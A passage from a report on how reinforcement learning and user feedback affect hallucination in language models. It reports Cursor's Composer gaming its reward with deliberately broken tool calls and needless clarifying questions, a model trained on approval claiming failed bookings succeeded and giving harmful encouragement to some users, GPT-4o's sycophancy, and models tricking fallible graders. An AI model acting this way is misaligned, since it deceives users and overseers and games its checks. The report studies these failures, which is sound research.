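For a question that the model gets right 1% of the time, the variation is about ten times the average, so learning is erratic. If the model always gives the same wrong answer, every attempt earns zero and training never moves it away from that answer. Both points are correct, but they explain why training might leave an error in place, not why it would create new ones. Third, Li and Ng argue that a model must keep trying varied answers to find the rewarded ones, and that this variety makes false statements more likely. That could create new errors, but they assume the need for variety in their proof instead of deriving it.

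### Questions with no answer

The best-controlled evidence comes from comparing the same models before and after reinforcement learning. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four open models with up to 8 billion parameters on competition mathematics, then tested them on problems with no answer.

They made many of these problems by removing information from ordinary ones. In one problem, someone writes consecutive positive integers starting with 1 on a blackboard and erases one. The solver has to find the erased number from the average of the remaining numbers. Without the words "starting with 1", the problem has many solutions. A model trained in the usual way assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

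All prompts told the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. On a separate set of unanswerable problems written by people, one version of Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters gave this reply 30% of the time before training and 8% afterwards. The other models also gave it less often after training. Every training problem had an answer, so "I don't know" never earned a reward.

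To remedy this, Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and gave one point for answering "I don't know" to those. The same model then refused 85% of the human-written unanswerable problems. It also refused 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, up from 9% with ordinary training. The training problems were all mathematical, so the refusals carried over to another subject.

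This also lowered the model's accuracy on five sets of answerable mathematics problems, by between 0 and 7 percentage points. When half of the training problems were unanswerable, another model's average accuracy fell from about 55% to 45%. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, hardly learned to refuse from the 10% mixture.

The 99% figure also calls for caution, because Shi and colleagues did not test whether the model had begun to refuse factual questions it could answer. The model's mathematics scores show only that it did not refuse every question.

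### Rewarding an honest estimate of confidence

A reward can also give the model credit for knowing how likely it is to be right. According to Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, rewarding only right answers often makes a model's confidence less accurate and increases its wrong answers on other kinds of problem. In their method, the model gives an answer together with a number for its confidence. The reward combines a point for a right answer with a Brier score, a standard measure of how good a forecast is. In its simplest form the combination is

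reward = r − (q − r)²

where r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence.

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right about a museum's hours. If it states 90% confidence, its average reward is 0.30 − (0.3 × 0.01 + 0.7 × 0.81), or −0.27. If it states 30%, its average reward is 0.30 − (0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09), or 0.09. Stating the true probability always gives the highest average reward.

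Damani and colleagues report that this reward improved both accuracy and confidence estimates. With this formula, though, an honest answer never has a negative expected reward, so the model still has a reason to answer every question. The better confidence estimates let a user, or a program with a confidence threshold, identify which answers to ignore.

### What later models show

Results from OpenAI's next generation of models suggest that reasoning and hallucination need not rise together. OpenAI said in its August 2025 system card for GPT-5 that one aim of training was to reduce factual hallucination. The table gives results on SimpleQA without web search. The last column is the remainder, which should be mostly questions the model declined to answer.

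| Model | Right | Hallucinated | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% |
| GPT-5 thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5 thinking mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The smaller model's hallucination rate fell by almost two thirds, but it knew no more than its predecessor. It had learned to abstain. The larger model improved only slightly on these questions. (OpenAI's figures for o3 here differ a little from those in the earlier card.)

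Improvements on longer answers were much larger. On prompts typical of ChatGPT conversations, with web search available, the share of claims with errors was 65% lower for GPT-5 thinking than for o3. On public tests that ask for detailed answers, GPT-5 thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3, both with and without search.

OpenAI also trained GPT-5 thinking on tasks that it had made partly or wholly impossible, for instance by disabling a tool or removing an image, and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't complete them. In tests with broken browsing tools, the rate of deceptive responses was 61% for o3 and 11% for GPT-5 thinking. When a question referred to a missing image, the rates were 87% and 9%. On a broader test of questions that a model should decline, o3 abstained in 44% of cases and GPT-5 thinking in 53%. The gains were largest in situations close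 to those in training, but OpenAI changed too much between the two models for anyone to isolate the effect of these rewards.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the same pattern. On conversations where users had reported factual errors, GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol. Another test used a task that normally required web search, but the search tool was unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the missing tool ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra did.

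### From a group of answers to an update

A program can check a number against an answer key, but a biography may contain thirty claims and has no single correct version. To reward truth in such answers, researchers need a checker that compares the text with evidence. The two main experiments with such rewards both use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same prompt with one another.

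1. The model writes a group of answers to one prompt.
2. The checker gives each answer a reward, r.
3. A program calculates each answer's advantage, A = (r − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.
4. Training makes the tokens of an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.
5. A penalty, β × KL, keeps the model's predictions close to those of an earlier copy. KL is the same divergence that measured forgetting in the fine-tuning experiments.

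To prevent sudden changes, the fourth step maximises this quantity for each token:

min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

Here ρ is the token's new probability divided by its old one, and "clip" replaces any value outside the given range with the nearest limit. If ε is 0.2 and a token in a good answer had a probability of 0.50, raising that probability above 0.60 brings no further benefit in that update.

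Suppose a museum opens at ten on Tuesdays, and a model answers a question about its Tuesday hours four times. The table compares a reward for right answers with a reward for making no false claims.

| Answer | Reward for a right answer | Advantage | Reward for no false claim | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten o'clock | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +1 |
| Nine o'clock | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1 |
| Half past nine | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1 |
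| I don't know | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +1 |

Training with the first reward makes both "I don't know" and the two wrong answers less likely, while training with the second makes "I don't know" more likely.

The difference matters even more when the model does not know the right answer. Suppose its four answers are "nine o'clock", "half past nine" and "I don't know" twice. The first reward is zero for all four, so the model has no difference between them to learn from. The second, which rewards avoiding false claims, still favours abstaining over the two wrong times, so it can teach the model to stop guessing even when none of its answers is right.

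### Offline and online training at Meta

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used GRPO to train the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to write long factual answers. They checked the answers with a faster version of VeriScore, a program that uses language models to split an answer into claims, searches Google for evidence and decides whether the results support each claim. Running many steps at once cut the time per answer from about two minutes to under five seconds, which made it practical to check answers during training.

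For a correctly formatted answer with T claims, of which F had support, the full reward was

F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer, otherwise 0)

The first part measures precision, with one added to T to avoid division by zero. The second rewards detail. The third comes from a language model that compares the answer with one from the original model. The weights λ and μ control how much the last two parts count, and the main experiment used λ = 0 and μ = 0.1.

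The precision term creates a confidence threshold of its own. If an answer already has F supported claims out of T, adding another with probability p of being supported raises the expected score only if

p > F / (T + 1)

If 15 of an answer's 20 claims are supported, adding another raises the expected precision score only if that claim is more than 71% likely to be supported. This threshold rises with the answer's accuracy. But an answer with no claims has a precision score of zero, the same as an answer whose claims are all false, so this part of the reward provides no incentive to abstain altogether.

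In this online training, the model keeps writing new answers to learn from. The researchers compared it with two offline methods, which use answers collected in advance. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model on the most accurate of ten answers to each prompt. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trained it to favour more accurate answers over less accurate ones of similar length. The table gives averages over six sets of test questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

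| Training | Claims with support | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then GRPO | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

Online training hardly improved precision compared with DPO, but its answers had more supported claims and did much better with the judge.

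Part of that advantage came from the reward, which included the judge's preference only in the online version. In a further experiment that rewarded precision alone, online training had a win rate of 43.5%. Moving from DPO to online training therefore accounts for about 6 points of the difference in win rate, and adding the judge's preference accounts for about 11.

Without that preference, the model learned to raise its score in ways that didn't help users. When the reward combined only precision and detail, precision rose to 74.5% and answers averaged 38.3 supported claims. Both results were better than in the main experiment, and factual measures alone would have ranked this model first. But its win rate fell to 36.9% because it filled its answers with true but irrelevant general facts. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes is replied that he is an immigration attorney,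 then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

### All or nothing

Chen, Asai and colleagues used a simpler reward, called a binary retrieval-augmented reward. Before training, they collected up to ten web pages for each prompt. When the model wrote an answer, a program found the most relevant passages, and a larger language model compared them with the whole answer. The reward was 1 if the larger model found no contradictions and 0 if it found any, however many.

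They trained versions of Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion parameters and compared this reward with a graded reward equal to the share of claims that VeriScore judged correct. The table gives the main results for the larger model. Long answers include biographies, and short answers come from the PopQA and GPQA tests. AlpacaEval uses a language model to judge the quality of answers to ordinary requests.

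| Training | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 |
| GRPO, graded reward | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| GRPO, all-or-nothing reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

The researchers emphasise a 39.3% reduction, which is the relative fall from 61.9% to 37.5%. Their summary also reports 44.4% and 21.7% fewer wrong answers on PopQA and GPQA, but these figures are percentage points. Wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8% on PopQA, a relative reduction of about 62%, and from 50.0% to 28.3% on GPQA, a relative reduction of about 43%.

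The graded reward reduced false claims in long answers almost as much, but it badly damaged their quality. An answer with nine true claims and one false one has a graded score of 0.90, and adding ten obvious truths raises this to 0.95 without correcting anything. The all-or-nothing score stays at zero until the model removes or corrects the false claim. Chen, Asai and colleagues found that the model trained on the graded reward tended towards vague, high-level statements and true but irrelevant ones.

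Small errors by the checker may also do more damage with a graded score. Suppose four equally good answers score 0.79, 0.80, 0.81 and 0.82 because of random noise in the checking. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation turns these scores into advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, so training strongly favours one answer. If a pass/fail score had given all four a 1, their advantages would all have been zero. The Meta experiment avoided this problem by subtracting the average without dividing by the standard deviation.

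Quality still fell with a binary score that gave one point to any answer in which at least half the claims passed VeriScore. A rating from 0 to 10 by the same model that checked for contradictions also failed, because the trained model learned which styles received higher ratings. The successful version combined a strict standard with a judgement of the whole answer.

The harm to quality seems to come from giving partial credit for true statements without checking whether they are useful, rather than from grading itself. The Meta reward was also graded, but its extra term for the judge's preference kept the win rate above 50%.

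### More knowledge, fewer claims or more abstention

A model's hallucination rate can fall because it knows more, says less or declines more questions. The results for the all-or-nothing reward make it fairly clear which of these happened.

On biographies, the average number of claims per answer fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. Almost all the claims that disappeared were therefore false, which makes the answers better for readers but does not mean the model gained knowledge.

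The model could answer short questions with "I don't know", and after training it did so on 55.2% of PopQA questions and 27.5% of GPQA questions. The results below are per 100 questions, calculated from the published percentages.

| Test and model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, before training | 20 | 71 | 8 |
| PopQA, after training | 18 | 27 | 55 |
| GPQA, before training | 49 | 50 | 1 |
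| GPQA, after training | 44 | 28 | 28 |

Most of the answers the model stopped giving would have been wrong, but it also lost some right ones. It would therefore score slightly worse on a leaderboard that counts only right answers, which is the problem Kalai and colleagues describe.

When the researchers didn't allow the model to abstain, training barely changed its accuracy, which went from 20.2% to 20.6% on PopQA and from 48.2% to 48.8% on GPQA. Training had taught the model when to answer, without adding or removing much knowledge.

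In the Meta results, by contrast, the average number of supported claims rose from 23.5 to 29.0, and the number of unsupported ones fell from 22.1 to 10.8. The model may have become better at recalling what it had learned in pretraining because it now wrote a chain of thought before answering. Some of the extra claims may also have been general facts that were easy to get right. The training gave the model scores and examples of its own writing, not the text of the search results, so it had little opportunity to learn new facts.

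An all-or-nothing reward creates a strong incentive to make fewer claims. If each claim in an answer is independently 95% likely to be right, an answer with ten claims has a 60% chance of earning the point and an answer with five has a 77% chance. Adding a claim can never raise the expected reward, however likely the claim is to be right, and an empty answer would always earn the point because it contradicts nothing.

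Chen, Asai and colleagues found that with a weak KL penalty, the model avoided errors by giving very short, uninformative answers. Tripling the penalty restored the detail. They also stopped training if the model's score on any general test fell by more than 10%, so the model kept its general abilities partly because of when they stopped. A developer who used the same reward without these precautions could get a much less useful model.

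### Beyond the training topics

The gains from rewarding checked claims seem to carry over to new questions reasonably well. The Meta researchers based their training prompts partly on examples from LongFact, one of the six test sets. Yet the share of supported claims rose more on a harder and less similar set (from 22.2% to 54.8%) than on LongFact (from 60.0% to 79.4%).

The all-or-nothing reward also left unrelated skills largely intact. Across ten tests that included mathematics, programming and following instructions, the larger Qwen3 model averaged 61.6 before training and 62.2 after it, while the smaller model's average fell from 58.7 to 58.2. The rule for stopping training makes this weaker evidence than it looks, but the graded reward did worse, lowering both averages.

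Li and Ng tested whether checking a model's reasoning as well as its answers would improve both truthfulness and mathematics. They trained models on 8,000 mathematics problems and 2,000 factual questions paired with relevant Wikipedia passages. For the factual questions, a checker scored each sentence of the model's reasoning 1 if the passages supported it, −1 if they contradicted it and 0 otherwise. They added the average score to the reward for a right answer. Training also treated each sentence separately, so a true sentence could become more likely even when the final answer was wrong.

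A base version of Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters improved from 38.2% to 58.4% on TruthfulQA, and from 65.2% to 89.5% on school mathematics problems. Training on mathematics may account for much of the gain in mathematics. But the method also beat ordinary GRPO trained on the same data, on competition mathematics and on choosing between true and false answers, so checking the reasoning seems to have helped.

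### When the checker or its documents are wrong

All of these rewards measure how well an answer agrees with a checker's evidence, so they measure truth only to the extent that the checker and the evidence are right.

The all-or-nothing checker penalises only contradictions, so an answer with an invented detail about an obscure museum still earns the point if none of the stored pages mention that detail. The detail is a hallucination on the broad definition, because nothing supports it. Rewarding such answers could teach a model to invent things that are hard to check. VeriScore requires support for each claim, so it penalises a true claim about the museum if its search finds no support for it. This could teach a model to avoid obscure subjects.

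The all-or-nothing experiment gives some reassurance about invented claims. During training, the checker flagged only contradictions. For the final tests, Chen, Asai and colleagues used a different model as the checker and required evidence for each claim. The trained model still improved greatly by this stricter standard, so its gains can't have come mainly from claims that the stored pages did not cover.

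Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta likewise used different models to check answers during training and in the final tests. But both versions of the checker split answers into claims and searched Google for support, so they could make the same mistakes. The researchers left out human checks because of the cost, which an earlier study put at about $4 per answer.

When people have reviewed automatic checkers, they have often disagreed with them. OpenAI found that human reviewers agreed with its automatic fact-checker on 75% of claims. After inspecting the disagreements, it concluded that the program tended to find real errors that the reviewers had missed, but a quarter of claims is still a large share to leave in dispute. In the mathematics study, two of the researchers reviewed 300 problems that a model had altered to make them unanswerable, and judged about 87% of the alterations correct.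 Some of the remaining problems still had answers, so training on them would have rewarded a model for refusing questions it could have solved.

Errors of this kind matter more in training than in a test, where they shift the score. The model produces thousands of answers in training, and any type of false answer that regularly gets past the checker becomes more common. OpenAI warns that models may learn to "trick" fallible graders and to sound more confident than their reasoning justifies. The quality judge in the Qwen3 experiment had a weakness that would encourage this. Correcting a factual error in one answer raised that answer's score by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale, and training on the judge's scores increased false claims.

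False documents in the evidence can also teach a model errors. Neither the Qwen3 nor the Meta experiment tested this by planting some. Suppose a museum has moved its opening time from nine to ten, but the stored page still lists nine. The checker will mark "ten o'clock" as a contradiction and "nine o'clock" as correct, so even a model that began with the right answer will learn to give the wrong one. Removing the page afterwards would not correct the model, because the error would already be in its weights.

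## Learning from users after release: Cursor and GPT-4o

A fact-checking program that relies on a museum's out-of-date page will approve the wrong opening time, but a visitor who finds the door locked will learn that it's wrong. Training a released model on its users' reactions could therefore correct errors that automatic checkers miss. But users also react to speed, tone and flattery, and they often can't tell whether an answer is true.

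### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor is a code editor with AI models built in. One of them, Composer, is an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code to make the changes a programmer describes. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor updates Composer's weights using the behaviour of its users.

Coding models mostly train in simulated environments. A simulation can reproduce a programmer's computer quite faithfully, but Jackson and colleagues say that it is much harder to reproduce the programmer. Real sessions avoid the problem. Each cycle takes about five hours:

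1. Cursor gives users the current version of the model and records how they respond to its work.
2. Software converts billions of tokens from these sessions into rewards.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model's weights.
4. Cursor runs the new version through a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, to check that it has not become significantly worse at anything.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version and begins again.

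The short cycle keeps the data almost entirely on-policy, because users are nearly always reacting to the version being trained. But their reactions are noisy, so each update needs a very large batch of them.

Cursor ran an A/B test of Composer 1.5, giving different versions to different users at the same time. With the new training, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent a dissatisfied follow-up message 3.13% less often. Delays also fell by 10.3%, which alone could have made some users less dissatisfied. The improvements are small, and Jackson and colleagues give no starting rates or margins of error.

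The results show that users kept slightly more of Composer's code, but the reported measures did not include hallucination. An edit that a programmer keeps is probably better than one the programmer deletes, but it may still contain an undiscovered bug. Composer also makes statements about its work, such as that a function is no longer in use, and a programmer may keep an edit even if Composer's explanation of it is false.

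### Broken tool calls and needless questions

Composer also found two ways to avoid low rewards without doing better work.

The model has to write a tool call in a valid format to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid calls. Composer then began to deliberately produce broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples never received a negative reward.

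This could happen even though a broken call never earned a reward. Suppose that on a hard task the model makes a valid attempt 90% of the time and a broken call 10% of the time. Most valid attempts fail, so training makes them less likely. The probabilities have to add up to 1, so broken calls become more likely. Cursor solved the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

In the other reward hack, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and code it hadn't written couldn't lower its score. Some clarifying questions are useful, such as when a chatbot asks which of two museums a visitor means. But under this reward, asking never became worse than editing, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward. A model that learns to answer "I don't know" to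 everything exploits its reward in much the same way.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk with real users but also harder to get away with, because users trying to finish their work will object. This argument is persuasive for hacks that annoy people, but it doesn't cover false statements that users believe, which would raise the reward without bringing complaints.

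An earlier Cursor system shows that user reactions can teach a model when to stay silent. The Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts or ignores it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate its reward with 0.75 points for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and zero for showing nothing. If a suggestion has probability p of acceptance, its expected reward is

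0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model should make a suggestion only if users would accept it more than 25% of the time. The reward that Cursor used was more complicated, but it followed the same idea.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If users had accepted 300 of 1,000 suggestions from the old model, they would accept about 303 of 790 from the new one. Nearly all the lost suggestions would therefore be ones users didn't want. This is a good result for abstention, though the reward measures whether programmers accept the code, not whether it is correct.

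### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this tendency to please or agree with users "sycophancy".

OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback, which had made answers "overly supportive but disingenuous". In a longer account on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it said that it trains its models with several rewards at once, for things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

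That signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But OpenAI believed the update's changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The update had also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment separating the changes' effects.

An example with invented numbers shows how an extra reward can have this effect. A user believes a museum opens at nine and asks the chatbot to confirm it, but the museum opens at ten. A correct answer scores 1 for accuracy and 0.5 for user approval, while an agreeable answer scores 0 for accuracy and 0.9 for approval.

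| Weight on accuracy | Weight on approval | Correct answer | Agreeable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

The agreeable answer wins once the weight on accuracy falls below about 0.29. Neither reward has changed, and each is reasonable on its own.

OpenAI's automatic tests of the update's behaviour generally looked good before release. So did the A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the model and seemed to like it. But OpenAI's A/B tests rely on measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which are much the same signal that it had used for training, so a model that had learned to please people would naturally pass.

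Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The tests OpenAI used to approve releases did not cover sycophancy, and the company decided to release the model because users had reacted well to it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

Neither account reports whether false statements became more common. Praise can be excessive without being false, but a chatbot that confirms a user's mistaken belief is hallucinating under the broad definition. OpenAI tested its models for hallucination at the time, but mainly to track progress, and poor results did not directly block a release. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination and deception as possible reasons to block a release.

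### How much do people prefer agreement?

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found that people's preference for flattery is weaker and less consistent than it might seem. They examined three datasets in which people had chosen between models' answers, and used a language model to grade how far each answer agreed with the user. For each dataset, they took the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer and subtracted the share in which people preferred the less agreeable one.

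The difference was 10.6 percentage points in a dataset from Anthropic, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare models, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries. Much of the preference for agreement appeared where the user was right. But when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the difference rose to 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and fell to −2.3 in Community Alignment. The result seems to depend heavily on who gives the feedback and what they think their job is. Chatbot Arena's voters probably resemble ChatGPT users more closely than Community Alignment's annotators do.

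A weak average preference for agreeable answers can still have a large effect in training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that sycophancy increases when agreeable answers are overrepresented among the highest-reward answers. If agreeable answers make up 20% of a model's answers but 40% of its highest-reward ones, training will favour them, even if most people comparing two answers have no preference.

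Models can also become more sycophantic when the feedback comes from another model instead of users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with rewards from an automatic judge, whose instructions either emphasised or suppressed values such as supportiveness and empathy. After 1,000 steps, the models trained with the emphasised values agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often. Placing a matching user profile just before the question had a larger effect without any training, raising inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points across 14 models. This fits OpenAI's observation that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases.

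### Training a model for approval

In an earlier experiment, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for approval, using positive and negative ratings from users simulated by other language models. After each round of training, they collected ratings of the new version's answers and trained it on those.

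In one task, a user asked the chatbot to book something, like a flight, and the booking tool returned an error. Only the chatbot could see the error, and users tended to rate it badly if it mentioned the error. It learned to say that the booking had succeeded. At other times it carried on as though it had never tried to book, or asked whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

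The false confirmation is a hallucination, even though the error message in the prompt gave the model all the evidence it needed. Training on approval taught the model to misreport that evidence.

Williams and colleagues also found that a model can learn harmful behavior even when only a few users reward it. In a therapy-like task, they made only 2% of the simulated users likely to reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to identify these users from their background information and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

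The researchers tried to prevent such behaviour by having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data, with mixed results. In the booking task, the chatbot stopped lying about successful bookings but learned to steer people away from booking, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy often showed no difference between the trained models and the original, so the test that OpenAI lacked in April 2025 might not have caught every problem of this kind.

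Williams and colleagues built their simulated users to give exploitable feedback, and they accept that these don't represent real users in every setting. Their experiment shows what training does when approval and truth conflict, but it doesn't measure how often that happens. However, they cite a study by Wen and colleagues with human participants, in which training on people's feedback led models to mislead them about answers to factual and programming questions.

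### What a user's correction adds

Users can also supply information that a model has no other way to get. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (September 2026) measured how much this information helps in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They collected real conversations in which a user had objected to an answer, and asked two models to improve the answer, once with the objection in the prompt and once without. They used only objections that would apply to anyone asking the same question, which excluded about half of them, such as a user's later remark that a pasta recipe should have been vegan.

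They also planted errors in good answers to difficult questions, mainly about programming and mathematics. For example, they removed the condition from a database command for deleting inactive accounts, so that it would delete every account. The table gives the share of problems that each model fixed.

| Problems and model | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
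| Real conversations, Qwen3 8B | 26% | 53% |
| Planted errors, Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% |

The smaller Qwen3 improved by more than 30 percentage points on planted errors. Feedback that only marked the answer as wrong, which carries little more information than a thumbs-down, still improved Gemini by about 3 points and Qwen3 by about 10.

The figures for real conversations need some caution. They measure whether the revised answer dealt with the user's objection, so a model that gave in to a mistaken user would count as successful. A language model judged whether each revision had succeeded, and its verdicts agreed poorly with a human reviewer's. Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, was only 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors. The planted-error results are better evidence about correctness, but the feedback there was accurate by design,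 because the model that planted each error also wrote the message explaining how to fix it.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues then tested whether an automatic judge would recognise a successful correction. They selected cases where the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem and the other revision had not, and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which was better. In real conversations, it chose the corrected answer 34% of the time when Gemini 3 Flash had written the revisions and 54% of the time when Qwen3 had. Otherwise it preferred the uncorrected answer or called a tie.

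Part of the reason seems to be that a model is worse at judging corrections it could not have made itself. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen3's revisions of answers with planted errors, it picked the correct revision 87.7% of the time if it had been able to fix the error without feedback, and 72.2% of the time if it had needed feedback. Revisions made without feedback also changed style more and content less, and the judge appeared to favour such changes. A developer who used this kind of judge to calculate rewards could train a model to prefer well-presented mistakes.

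### Turning conversations into weight updates

All of these corrections stayed in the prompt. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., March 2026) presents a method for moving them into the weights. It uses the same kind of on-policy self-distillation as the experiment with new facts from Wikipedia, but the teacher sees the user's next message instead of an article.

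For each token yᵢ in the original answer, the method calculates

Aᵢ = log [ P(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) / P(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens) ]

Here x is the conversation up to the answer, and o is the user's next message. Suppose the model wrote that a museum opens at nine and had given "nine" a probability of 0.60. The user replied, "I'm outside and the sign says ten." With that reply in the prompt, the probability of "nine" falls to 0.03, so A is log(0.03 / 0.60), or about −3.0. Training then makes "nine" less likely the next time someone asks, even with no complaint in the prompt. If the user had moved on to an unrelated question, the two probabilities would have been almost equal and the weights would barely have changed.

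The researchers trained four small open models on 14,000 real conversations from a collection weighted towards conversations with signs of feedback. They also tried a random selection of the same size. The table gives scores for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3.

| Test | Before | After conversations with feedback | After random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answers (AlpacaEval) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
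| Following instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Mathematics and programming (ArenaHard) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The scores improved slightly, and the model did not lose its other abilities. Older OpenAI models had written the answers in these conversations, so the training was off-policy. Training a smaller Qwen3 model only to reproduce those answers cut its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9, whereas the new method raised it to 46.1. The method evidently extracted something useful from the users' replies.

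None of these tests measures hallucination. MMLU-Pro comes closest, but it is multiple-choice, so it can't measure whether a model invents facts in its own sentences.

In another experiment, a simulated user preferred short, casual answers. After only 50 interactions, the trained model's answers beat the original's more than 85% of the time. When the user's preference was reversed, the model soon adapted. Adapting this quickly is useful for style, but a user with a false belief might be able to change the model's answers just as quickly.

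The method offers little protection against this. Its prompt instructs the teacher to use the later message to guide its answer. Chen, Su and colleagues found that a single instruction to trust an outside claim removed models' resistance to wrong claims. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot by itself distinguish benign from malicious feedback.

*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan et al., 2026) divides each user message into parts before training on it. In the paper's example, a user corrects a fact, asks for a kitchen analogy and requests an unrelated poem, all in one message. The correction becomes part of the model's default behaviour, a separate set of added weights learns when an analogy would be useful, and the poem request has no effect. This prevents one person's taste from becoming everyone's default. But the model itself sorts the parts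 according to what the original task required, and nothing checks the user's correction against outside evidence. The category for factual corrections also includes length limits, so it doesn't separate matters of fact from other task requirements.

### Learning from games instead of people

*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, March 2026) uses text from a model's environment instead of a user's opinion. The model first attempts a task many times and writes down general lessons from what happened. A copy of the model with those lessons in its prompt then acts as the teacher, and the original learns to match the copy's predictions without having the lessons in its own prompt. The process then repeats with the updated model.

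The researchers describe this as learning from deployment, but they tested it on two small puzzle games without human users. In Frozen Lake, a player crosses a grid without falling into holes, and in Sokoban, the player pushes a box to a target. The models were not told the rules. After each move, the game showed what had happened and the new position.

| Model and game | No lessons | Lessons in the prompt | Lessons trained into the weights |
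|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, Sokoban | 7.5% | 18.2% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, Frozen Lake | 7.3% | 23.8% | 31.1% |

These are the shares of puzzles solved after the first round. Training the Sokoban model with raw records of its games instead of written lessons raised its score only to 7.8%. Lessons from the model's own games helped more than those from a larger model. The method largely preserved performance on a separate test of following instructions, while an off-policy version reduced it.

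Dong and colleagues did not measure hallucination either. A model that learns where it can push a box has presumably learned some true things about the game, but the training does not check the lessons the model writes down, so a wrong lesson could go into the weights along with the right ones.

Unlike a user's reactions, the game's reports are always correct. Software can sometimes provide equally reliable corrections during ordinary work. When Cursor trained Composer 2.5, the model sometimes called a tool that didn't exist. One such mistake among hundreds of calls would hardly affect the final reward, so Cursor inserted a list of the available tools at the point of the mistake and trained the model towards the probabilities it gave with that list in its context. The list is correct regardless of what the user thinks of the result.

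### When users can supply the truth

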